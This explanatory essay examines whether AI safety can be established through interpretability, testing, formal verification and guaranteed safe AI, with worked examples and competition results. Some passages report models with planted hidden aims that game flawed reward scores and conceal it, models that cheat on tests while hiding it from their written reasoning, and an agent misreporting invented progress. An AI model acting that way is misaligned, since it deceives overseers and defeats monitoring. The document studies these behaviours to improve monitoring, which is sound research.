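The method also takes a lot of computing. For a network of a given width with L layers, the size of the transcoders grows with L² + 3L, so going from 18 layers to 36 makes them 3.7 times as large. Barez and colleagues report that a set for Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights, took about 3,844 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They found only a few published uses.

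### Swapping a spider for an ant

An example from a July 2026 paper by Anthropic's researchers shows how convincing an intervention can be. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude continues with 8. The model may work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, or it may have learned to associate webs and legs directly with 8. The output can't show which, because the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

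Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the missing step with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a tiny change in the hidden state there would change the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final hidden state ÷ change in hidden state at layer ℓ)

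J is a table of numbers, because each entry in one hidden state can affect every entry in the other. Averaging across prompts filters out effects specific to one prompt. Multiplying a hidden state by J and passing the result through the model's output layer ranks the words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. In the middle layers, "spider" ranked high.

To test whether the model used the information they had read out, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the hidden state contained, then swapped the two amounts. For example, a state with 3.0 of spider and 0.2 of ant would then have 0.2 of spider and 3.0 of ant, with everything else unchanged. When they let the calculation continue, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

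They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would simply have inserted a new answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

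The researchers also tested how much of what a probe finds affects the model's answer. They built a probe for each unspoken concept and split it into two parts, one that the lens's word directions could express and the remainder. The first part usually made up 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping along it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping along the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the first part was held fixed. The model therefore hardly used most of the information the probe had picked up when producing these answers.

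Another experiment shows even more clearly that a representation can be present in a model without being used for the task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

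The evidence outside Anthropic's own models is more mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes his team's attempt to replicate the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. His invited commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He believes the central claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read, but his team could not reproduce the results on poetry or arithmetic. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the test didn't show that Qwen had used the concept as an intermediate step. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy, and that his team's errors or a weaker model could explain the other failures.

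### Why a partial account cannot show absence

The spider experiment shows that something is in the model and has an effect. Companies and regulators often want to know that something is absent, such as a hidden aim. An incomplete method can't establish this, because the aim may be in a part of the model that the method doesn't cover.

In a harmless demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of a certain width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. An inspector using only the lens would have concluded that the model wasn't counting. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. Making the same swap while the model was continuing the text didn't change where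 the lines broke. The model was evidently tracking length in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

The researchers think the lens could miss harmful behaviour in the same way if training had reinforced that behaviour until it became automatic. The lens also works with one token at a time, so it can miss a plan whose main idea has no single-word name. The part of the hidden state that it describes accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance. The researchers therefore do not claim that their method is sufficient for monitoring.

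If a check finds no problem in a model, that is some evidence that there is none, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often the check detects problems that do exist. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden aim, and the check never raises a false alarm. If it catches nine in ten of the models with a hidden aim, a model that passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one. If it catches only one in ten, the chance is about 9 in 1,000, barely below the 10 in 1,000 before the check.

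To estimate how often they catch hidden aims, researchers plant some in models on purpose. One such model had learned to give answers that the flawed scoring systems used in its training would rate highly, and to conceal this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but showed neither word on any prompt for a comparison model. Nanda warns that planting an aim can make a model represent the subject all the time. An aim that arose during ordinary training might be much less conspicuous, and nobody can measure the catch rate for such aims without knowing how many remain unfound.

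### A complete account or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. Some still seek a complete causal account of what a model computes, even at great expense. Others want methods that help with particular tasks, such as monitoring a model or removing a piece of knowledge from it, and don't think they need to understand the rest.

The strongest reason to seek a complete account of a trained model is that only a complete account could show, by inspection, that the model lacks a particular mechanism. It might also predict what the model will do in untested conditions. Weight-sparse training may make such an account easier to produce by giving researchers simpler networks to describe. But the account would have to be short enough to use. If it consisted of millions of features and their interactions, it could be as hard to follow as MIRI's 100,000 logical rules,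 and Worden would say that it had only replaced one unmanageable theory with another.

Researchers who prefer useful tools can test them against simpler alternatives and drop any that do worse. Google DeepMind did this when it compared sparse autoencoders with probes, and a project whose only goal was complete understanding might not have run that test. Nanda wants to use the Jacobian lens to suggest hypotheses when a model has done something strange. In one case, the lens showed that Claude had internally marked suspicious search results as a prompt injection, text planted to hijack its instructions. Nanda says this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him on first reading. Investigators can then test such a hypothesis in other ways, so a tool that often raises false alarms may still save them time.

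I find the second position more persuasive for investigating and repairing models, where a partial explanation can be checked against the fault it is supposed to explain. It is a weaker basis for declaring a model safe. Barez and colleagues point out that much of this research assumes that understanding how a model works will make it safer, an assumption that remains largely untested.

### Written reasoning

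Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an easier source of information. The text is informative partly because the model relies on it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps for each token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a hard enough task, the text therefore shows some of the steps that led to the answer.

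On an easier task, the model may do all the work internally, and its written explanation can be wrong, as when Claude said it had carried the 1. Nanda considers written reasoning extremely useful for monitoring but doesn't think this will last forever, because larger models can do more within a single pass through their layers.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on what developers reward. Suppose a company marks a model down whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a test. This favours a model that doesn't cheat, but it equally favours one that cheats without mentioning it. The company could instead grade only the final work, so that leaving things out of the reasoning earns no extra reward. It would then have to tolerate some alarming passages, but those are the ones a monitor most needs to see.

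Training a model on what it writes can also change reasoning that it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give a principled reflection when interrupted and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added to its internal state, the score rose to 0.22. The effect was welcome in this case, but it suggests that training aimed only at a model's wording could alter what internal monitoring tools detect.

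A more drastic choice is to let models reason in lists of numbers instead of words. They would no longer have to reduce each intermediate result to a token, but there would be no text to read. Tools such as the Jacobian lens might still translate some of the numbers into words, though Nanda warns that long training in this style could make the numbers drift away from human language.

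## Can testing or proof cover every input?

Engineers can miss a fault when they inspect a model's internals, so they also need evidence from its behaviour. They can run the system on many inputs and count the failures, or try to prove that it behaves correctly on every input of a certain kind.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures, those that prevent safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that none is expected during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights. At an average of about 90 minutes per flight, this allows no more than about one such failure in a billion flight hours.

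Test flights alone could never establish this rate. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it. If they thought every failure rate equally likely before the test, the chance of another m hours without a failure is

n ÷ (n + m)

To have even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would first have to test it for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, they would need roughly three times as much testing.

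Self-driving cars face a similar target. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept cars that were only ten times safer. They quote the head of Volkswagen, Herbert Diess, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's road deaths, would be a disaster. If the cars have to be 100 times safer than human drivers, they can cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, or 400 million hours of driving at 25 miles an hour.

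A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would pass a billion hours in under three years. But the passengers would have been the test subjects, and the company would probably have retrained the network several times in that period, so the hours driven by old versions would be weaker evidence about the latest one.

### Credit for good design

Regulators can certify aircraft because manufacturers supplement test flights with an explanation of how each critical part works and why it meets its requirements. This explanation gives engineers some confidence before testing begins, which greatly reduces the testing they need.

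Suppose they are 95 per cent sure that a design contains no dangerous fault. A system without such a fault will never fail dangerously, so this one already has at least a 95 per cent chance of running for any number of hours without a dangerous failure. Testing only has to reduce the remaining doubt, which it does by exposing faults that cause frequent failures. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96 per cent, however often a faulty system fails. Without the prior confidence, the formula above gives a chance of about 9 per cent.

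Bloomfield and Rushby therefore count n failure-free hours as good evidence for another 10n. They point out that a manufacturer doesn't need evidence for a billion hours on the first day. The few aircraft in service in the first year might fly 100,000 hours between them, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Ten copies could complete that in six weeks. Each year's experience then supports a larger fleet the next year.

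The initial 95 per cent confidence is hard to justify for a neural network, because it has to come from reasons why the system works, and training produces weights without supplying any. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that learned components may not qualify for the tenfold credit. The credit depends on what engineers call possible perfection, a real chance that the system has no faults at all. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider this implausible for a learned model of any real-world task because its failures are too easy to find. If engineers already know of pictures that a network gets wrong, they can't be 95 per cent sure that it has no faults.

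A mathematical proof about the network could supply the missing reasons, at least for the faults that the proof rules out.

### What a verifier has to prove

To verify a neural network, someone chooses a region of inputs and a property that the output should have, and then shows that the output has the property for every input in the region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

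for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X the region and ψ the property. In practice, programs called verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. If a verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

A network with two inputs is enough to show why this is hard. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A ReLU's output is written max(0, z). Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

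y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Is y always at most 3? A million random tests would find no exception, but they would leave infinitely many inputs untried.

The proof method that needs the least computation works out the range of each step in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to answer the question. For y to reach 4, the sum and the difference would both have to be 2, so x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval bounds can't rule this out because they treat the two ReLUs as unrelated.

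Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Each ReLU's input is either positive or negative, and once its sign is known, the unit is a simple formula. (An input of exactly 0 can go in either case.)

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

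So y is at most 2, and "y is at most 3" is true even though intervals alone can't prove it.

A third method needs an amount of computation between these two. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most (z + 2) ÷ 2, a straight line that meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the range. Adding the lines for the two units cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. That bound is just tight enough for the proof, but it wouldn't prove that y is at most 2.5. Modern verifiers usually start with straight-line bounds like these. If the bounds are too loose, they split one unit into its two cases, recalculate, and continue until they have an answer or run out of time.

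Loose bounds are a much bigger problem in deeper networks because errors in one layer carry into the next. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals in place of tighter bounds for parts of a network, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Each extra unit that is split can double the number of cases. Two units give 4 cases, ten give 1,024, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can skip most of them, because many units keep the same sign throughout the region and one good bound may settle many cases at once. But no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network. The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. That places it in a large family of problems, including many puzzles and scheduling problems. A fast general solution to any one of them would give a fast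 solution to all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard early test for verifiers was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, takes in five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. A property might require that the network never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties and checked four of them on every network and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 checks.

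Originally, a question took between a few seconds and several days to answer, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers have now answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

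Some questions in the competition cover every state that a machine can be in, within stated limits. In one set, verifiers must determine whether a network with 1,000 to 4,000 weights correctly identifies the states from which a control system with two to six inputs can stay safe. The best verifiers answered all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Proof can therefore cover every input for small networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities.

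The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

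| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

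Most of the picture questions are about local robustness. A network is locally robust on a picture it classifies correctly if its answer stays the same when any or all of the pixel values change by a small amount.

Teams propose the questions, vote on which sets to include, and choose networks that verifiers might be able to handle, so the 94 per cent is not an estimate of the share of all networks that engineers could verify. But some teams removed the easiest questions in advance, so a lower rate on their sets partly reflects that choice.

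The proofs also depend on the verifier, a program that may itself have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its two makers had used an AI system, Claude Code, to write it in about two months. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may come out differently on a real machine. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules to deal with such cases but acknowledge that they can't eliminate them.

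### Why small transformers are harder than a large picture classifier

α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16 but only 123 of 200 about vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The amount by which the input may vary matters too, and some of the VGG-16 questions change only a single pixel. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms: a formal method can usually handle either few neurons or few changing inputs.

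Transformers are also harder to verify because splitting on the signs of ReLU inputs does not make all their calculations linear. In a plain ReLU network, fixing those signs leaves only addition and multiplication by fixed weights, which are easy to bound. But *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement (2026)* explains that attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. For example, if attention multiplies x by itself, where x lies between −1 and 1, treating the two factors as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1, even though a square is never negative. A transformer performs a vast number of such multiplications, and the paper contributes a tighter way to bound them.

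To keep the problems manageable, the competition used simplified transformers with two or three layers and let each pixel value change by at most 1 step out of 255. One verifier, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 questions. But the α,β-CROWN team, which made this set of questions, warns that the set may not expose false proofs, because the team had removed most of the pictures with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

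Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it. They measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no small change alters the answer. One network in the 2026 competition, trained to withstand changes of 2 steps out of 255, classified 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 per cent. When the same design was trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. In this case the network with the stronger guarantee was considerably less accurate, and people would barely notice even a change of 8 steps.

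### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. The user makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. This voting procedure is a classifier that is steadier than the network, because two nearly identical pictures produce nearly the same mixture of noisy copies.

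Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If p is more than one half, the vote has the same winner for every picture within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.46 when p is 0.993. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

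The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the pictures that get the winning answer from those that don't. If 99.3 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary is 2.46 standard deviations away, and the picture has to move that far before half the copies cross. With a boundary of any other shape, the picture could move at least as far before that happens.

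Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it. Suppose the network answers "ambulance" for each of 1,000 noisy copies, with σ at 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The user can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.46 = 0.62. In a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values, every value could change by nearly 3 steps out of 255 at once and the picture would still be within R of the original.

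The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large. Extra samples help little, since even 100,000 copies in full agreement would raise the radius only to about 0.95. More noise increases the radius for the same p, but also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which tends to lower p.

The method needs only the network's answers, so it works on networks of any size or opacity. This suggests that some things can be proved about a black box. But the guarantee covers the vote rather than the network's answer to the original picture, and it holds only in a small neighbourhood around that picture. Each vote also takes many runs. Text has no equivalent of faint noise on every pixel, so versions for language usually delete or replace words at random and need different formulas.

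### How far verification is from language models

The systems in the competition that most resemble a chatbot are two sentence classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. For each known sentence, the makers generated variations with the same meaning, drew the smallest box containing the lists of numbers for all the variations, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

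The verifiers found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes and proofs for the other 418. A counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence, so it doesn't necessarily mean the classifier would fail on real text. The proofs are limited too, because a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box. They also cover only the classifier's 4,000 weights and not the much larger model that produced the numbers.

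*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* applies a checking method to a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method tries to show that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers inside the model vary within a small range, and it uses a safety factor to allow for errors in its estimates. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the rate for GPT-2 fell to 40 per cent, and the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove the method sound, so these certificates are weaker than those of a conventional verifier.

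Another proposal is to verify a simpler substitute. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata (2026)* shows how to rewrite the kind of transformer used in chatbots as a network that reads text one token at a time, and then to approximate that network with a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton moves between a finite number of states as it reads and assigns each text a number, such as its probability. Researchers have long had methods for analysing automata. But the formal guarantees cover only a restricted type of transformer, and a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as the approximation is accurate. The proof would not help if the two differed on the rare inputs that worry safety engineers.

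Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Steerling-8B, which is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers on which α,β-CROWN left 77 questions unanswered. Memory already limits the verification of much smaller networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with one very wide hidden layer, and their main achievement was to split such work between two processors. Faster verifiers will close some of this gap, as they did for ACAS Xu, but those networks had only 300 units each.

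GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. A chatbot also chooses each token of its reply based on the text so far, so a proof about a whole reply, rather than a single token, would have to cover every reply the chatbot could produce.

### Robust answers can still be wrong

Local robustness would not guarantee correctness even if verifiers could prove it for the largest models. A network that labels every picture "dog" is robust, since no change to the pixels alters its answer. The vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. A verifier can prove that small changes to a correctly classified picture won't change a model's answer, but this doesn't correct its answers for the roughly 40 per cent it got wrong.

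The neighbourhoods are also tiny. One set of 100 questions is about whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's indoor camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them and proved the property in 93 cases. But a robot that rolls forward by a centimetre has left the proven region. Proofs around 10,000 test photographs would almost never apply to a new photograph, even of the same street, because it would differ from each of them by more than a few steps in some pixels.

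For language, it may not be desirable for a model's answer to stay the same when its input changes slightly. A model that gives the same advice about a dose of 5 milligrams and one of 50 is robust to a one-character change, but this robustness could be dangerous.

Researchers can choose more useful regions by describing pictures with a few meaningful numbers. For one set of questions, they trained a generator to draw the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate is close to the true distance for every picture the generator can draw from a certain range of inputs. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, answered 20 of 21 such questions, proving the claim in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. The pictures in these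 regions vary much more than they would if pixels could change by only a few steps. The proof still covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws fog.

Bensalem and colleagues define the quantity that a user really cares about as the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

failure probability = sum, over every wrongly handled input x, of the probability that x occurs

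A robustness proof rules out failure on certain inputs, but it doesn't show how likely those inputs are or how the system handles the rest. Bensalem and colleagues therefore argue for provable statistical guarantees instead of absolute ones, and want engineers to test the whole system in realistic simulations as well as the network by itself. Simulated cars can drive faster than real time, so engineers can test more driving in the same period. But the results are only as reliable as the simulation, and measuring rare failures still requires enormous samples.

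ACAS Xu avoids much of this difficulty because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can specify what the network should do across ranges of those quantities. Nobody can write a formula in terms of pixels for "there is a pedestrian ahead", let alone one in terms of tokens for "this advice is sound". Without such a formula, a verifier can prove the network correct only on inputs close to examples that people have already labelled.

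## Can correct behaviour be specified, and can every program be checked against it?

A rule about what a car does, such as never hitting a pedestrian, doesn't need to mention pixels. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving rules about an AI system's effects on the world. They doubt that tests alone can justify high confidence in powerful systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release.

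### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings respond to what it does. It must cover every effect that matters to safety, and where engineers are unsure, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. Engineers can put a probability on some events, such as rain. Human behaviour is often too complicated for that, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead contain a set of ways each person might behave, and the proof would then have to hold for all of them.

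The *safety specification* defines which outcomes in this model are acceptable. It may rule out an outcome or limit its probability. Ideally, society would agree on the limits through deliberation.

The *verifier* shows that the AI system meets the specification in the model. The strongest result is a proof that no violation can occur. If engineers can't prove that, they may still be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on an eleven-level scale, with ordinary tests near the bottom, and consider only the top three levels strong enough.

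The AI system itself can remain a black box, provided that the verifier can check either the system or each of its outputs.

### Balancing a small power grid

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, gives energy grid balancing as a possible use of such guarantees. A toy version with invented figures is simple enough for a complete proof. A grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose an AI system on a small island decides every second how much power a large battery should feed into the grid or absorb from it.

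The world model is a formula for the next second's frequency:

next x = x + 0.01 × (b + w)

Here x is the difference between the current frequency and 50 hertz, and b is the power from the battery in megawatts, which is negative when the battery absorbs power. The last term, w, is the surplus or shortage caused by changes in the wind and in demand. Nobody can predict w, but the model assumes that it always lies between −10 and 10 megawatts and that the battery can supply or absorb up to 20 megawatts.

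The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, so x must always be between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier checks each command before it reaches the battery. Since w can shift the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz in a second, the verifier approves a command only if x + 0.01b is between −0.4 and 0.4. Suppose the frequency is 50.3 hertz and the AI system commands the battery to sell 15 megawatts because the price is high. The sum is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the verifier rejects the command. If it didn't, a gust of wind could push the frequency to 50.55 hertz. The battery then follows a backup rule: absorb 10 megawatts when the frequency is at or above 50 hertz, and supply 10 when it is below. This brings the frequency to between 50.1 and 50.3 hertz.

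The proof has two steps. First, whenever the frequency is within its limits, the backup command passes the check. Second, any command that passes keeps the frequency within its limits for the next second. So if the frequency starts within its limits, it stays there for ever, whatever the AI system proposes. The proof covers infinitely many situations without analysing the network that generates the commands.

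### Can anyone specify harm?

The frequency rule leaves out most of what the islanders care about. If the AI system could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency within limits by cutting off the hospital. Engineers could add a rule to protect the hospital, but they would also have to think of people with medical equipment at home and whatever else the system might sacrifice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, known as Goodhart's law. A measurable substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for the substitute.

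Correct behaviour is much harder to specify for a chatbot than for a battery. Whether advice will hurt someone depends on many facts about that person, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. They would not have to predict the consequences, but they would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

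One reply is that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm based on causation. Similarly, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Ammann's proposal specifies what to compare an outcome with, but someone still has to list the outcomes that count as harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a rule for a whole machine can be easier to state than rules for its parts, as with the car and the pedestrian. Engineers can choose rules that are stricter than necessary. For example, they can keep a robot out of every occupied room without defining each way it might injure someone. Finally, most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what a system should aim for, so the problem isn't peculiar to formal proof, although this doesn't make harm any easier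 to define.

Even when people know what they want, they may specify it wrongly. Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary language into them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of agents, systems in which a language model chooses a series of actions. The translations are usually well formed, but they often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning.

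Suppose a hospital requires an agent to log in before it reads patient records, but the formula written to express this rule only requires the agent to do both at some point. The formula is well-formed, and a verifier will approve an agent that reads the records at 9:00 and logs in at 9:05. The hospital would then wrongly conclude from a valid proof that the agent logs in first.

The percentages may change, because Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty, which means that further studies will probably produce quite different figures. People can also catch such mistakes without reading the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose several specifications and generate cases in which those specifications give different results. A nurse who saw the log from 9:00 to 9:05 could say at once that it should not pass.

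### What the world model leaves out

The island's proof also relies on a false assumption in the model, that the battery can always supply 20 megawatts. If the battery ran flat after a few calm hours, the verifier might approve a command that the battery couldn't carry out. The frequency would then fall below 49.5 hertz, even though the proof contained no logical mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who read the island's formula could notice that it has no term for the battery's charge. For self-driving cars, they also recommend monitors that check the model's assumptions while the car is moving and switch to a backup if they no longer hold.

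Another answer is to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a specification proved in the model will hold in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the island's model has one chance in a million of being wrong in any given second. The guaranteed chance of staying within the limits is then about 92 per cent for a day, but only 7.5 per cent for 30 days. The true chance may be much higher, because an error in the model won't always cause a failure. Still, a guarantee over long periods requires an extremely accurate model.

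Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will soon have such models for the most serious threats from AI. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have never proved how a machine will behave in the physical world. He gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software was free of bugs, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

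His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He thinks the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if someone produced the proof, a buyer would need to inspect the machine down to its circuits to know that the proof applied to it.

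A commenter on the essay replied that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples of easy early tasks include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a particular place, and DNA synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens. A synthesiser that compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences can be specified in terms of strings of letters, without a model of the human body.

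The reply is right about hazards people can list in advance. But a new virus wouldn't be on the list, and Dickson expects AI to make new viruses more common. The narrow version of the proposal is therefore much easier to achieve than the general one, but it protects against fewer hazards. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used as one of a varied set of methods, but he thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

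For broader hazards, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must also be possible. But such a model might be a huge trained network. They admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to predict people, and they consider a black-box simulator a weak basis for a guarantee. They propose using a set of possible behaviours instead, which people can still read. However, a verifier will be able to approve fewer useful actions as that set grows.

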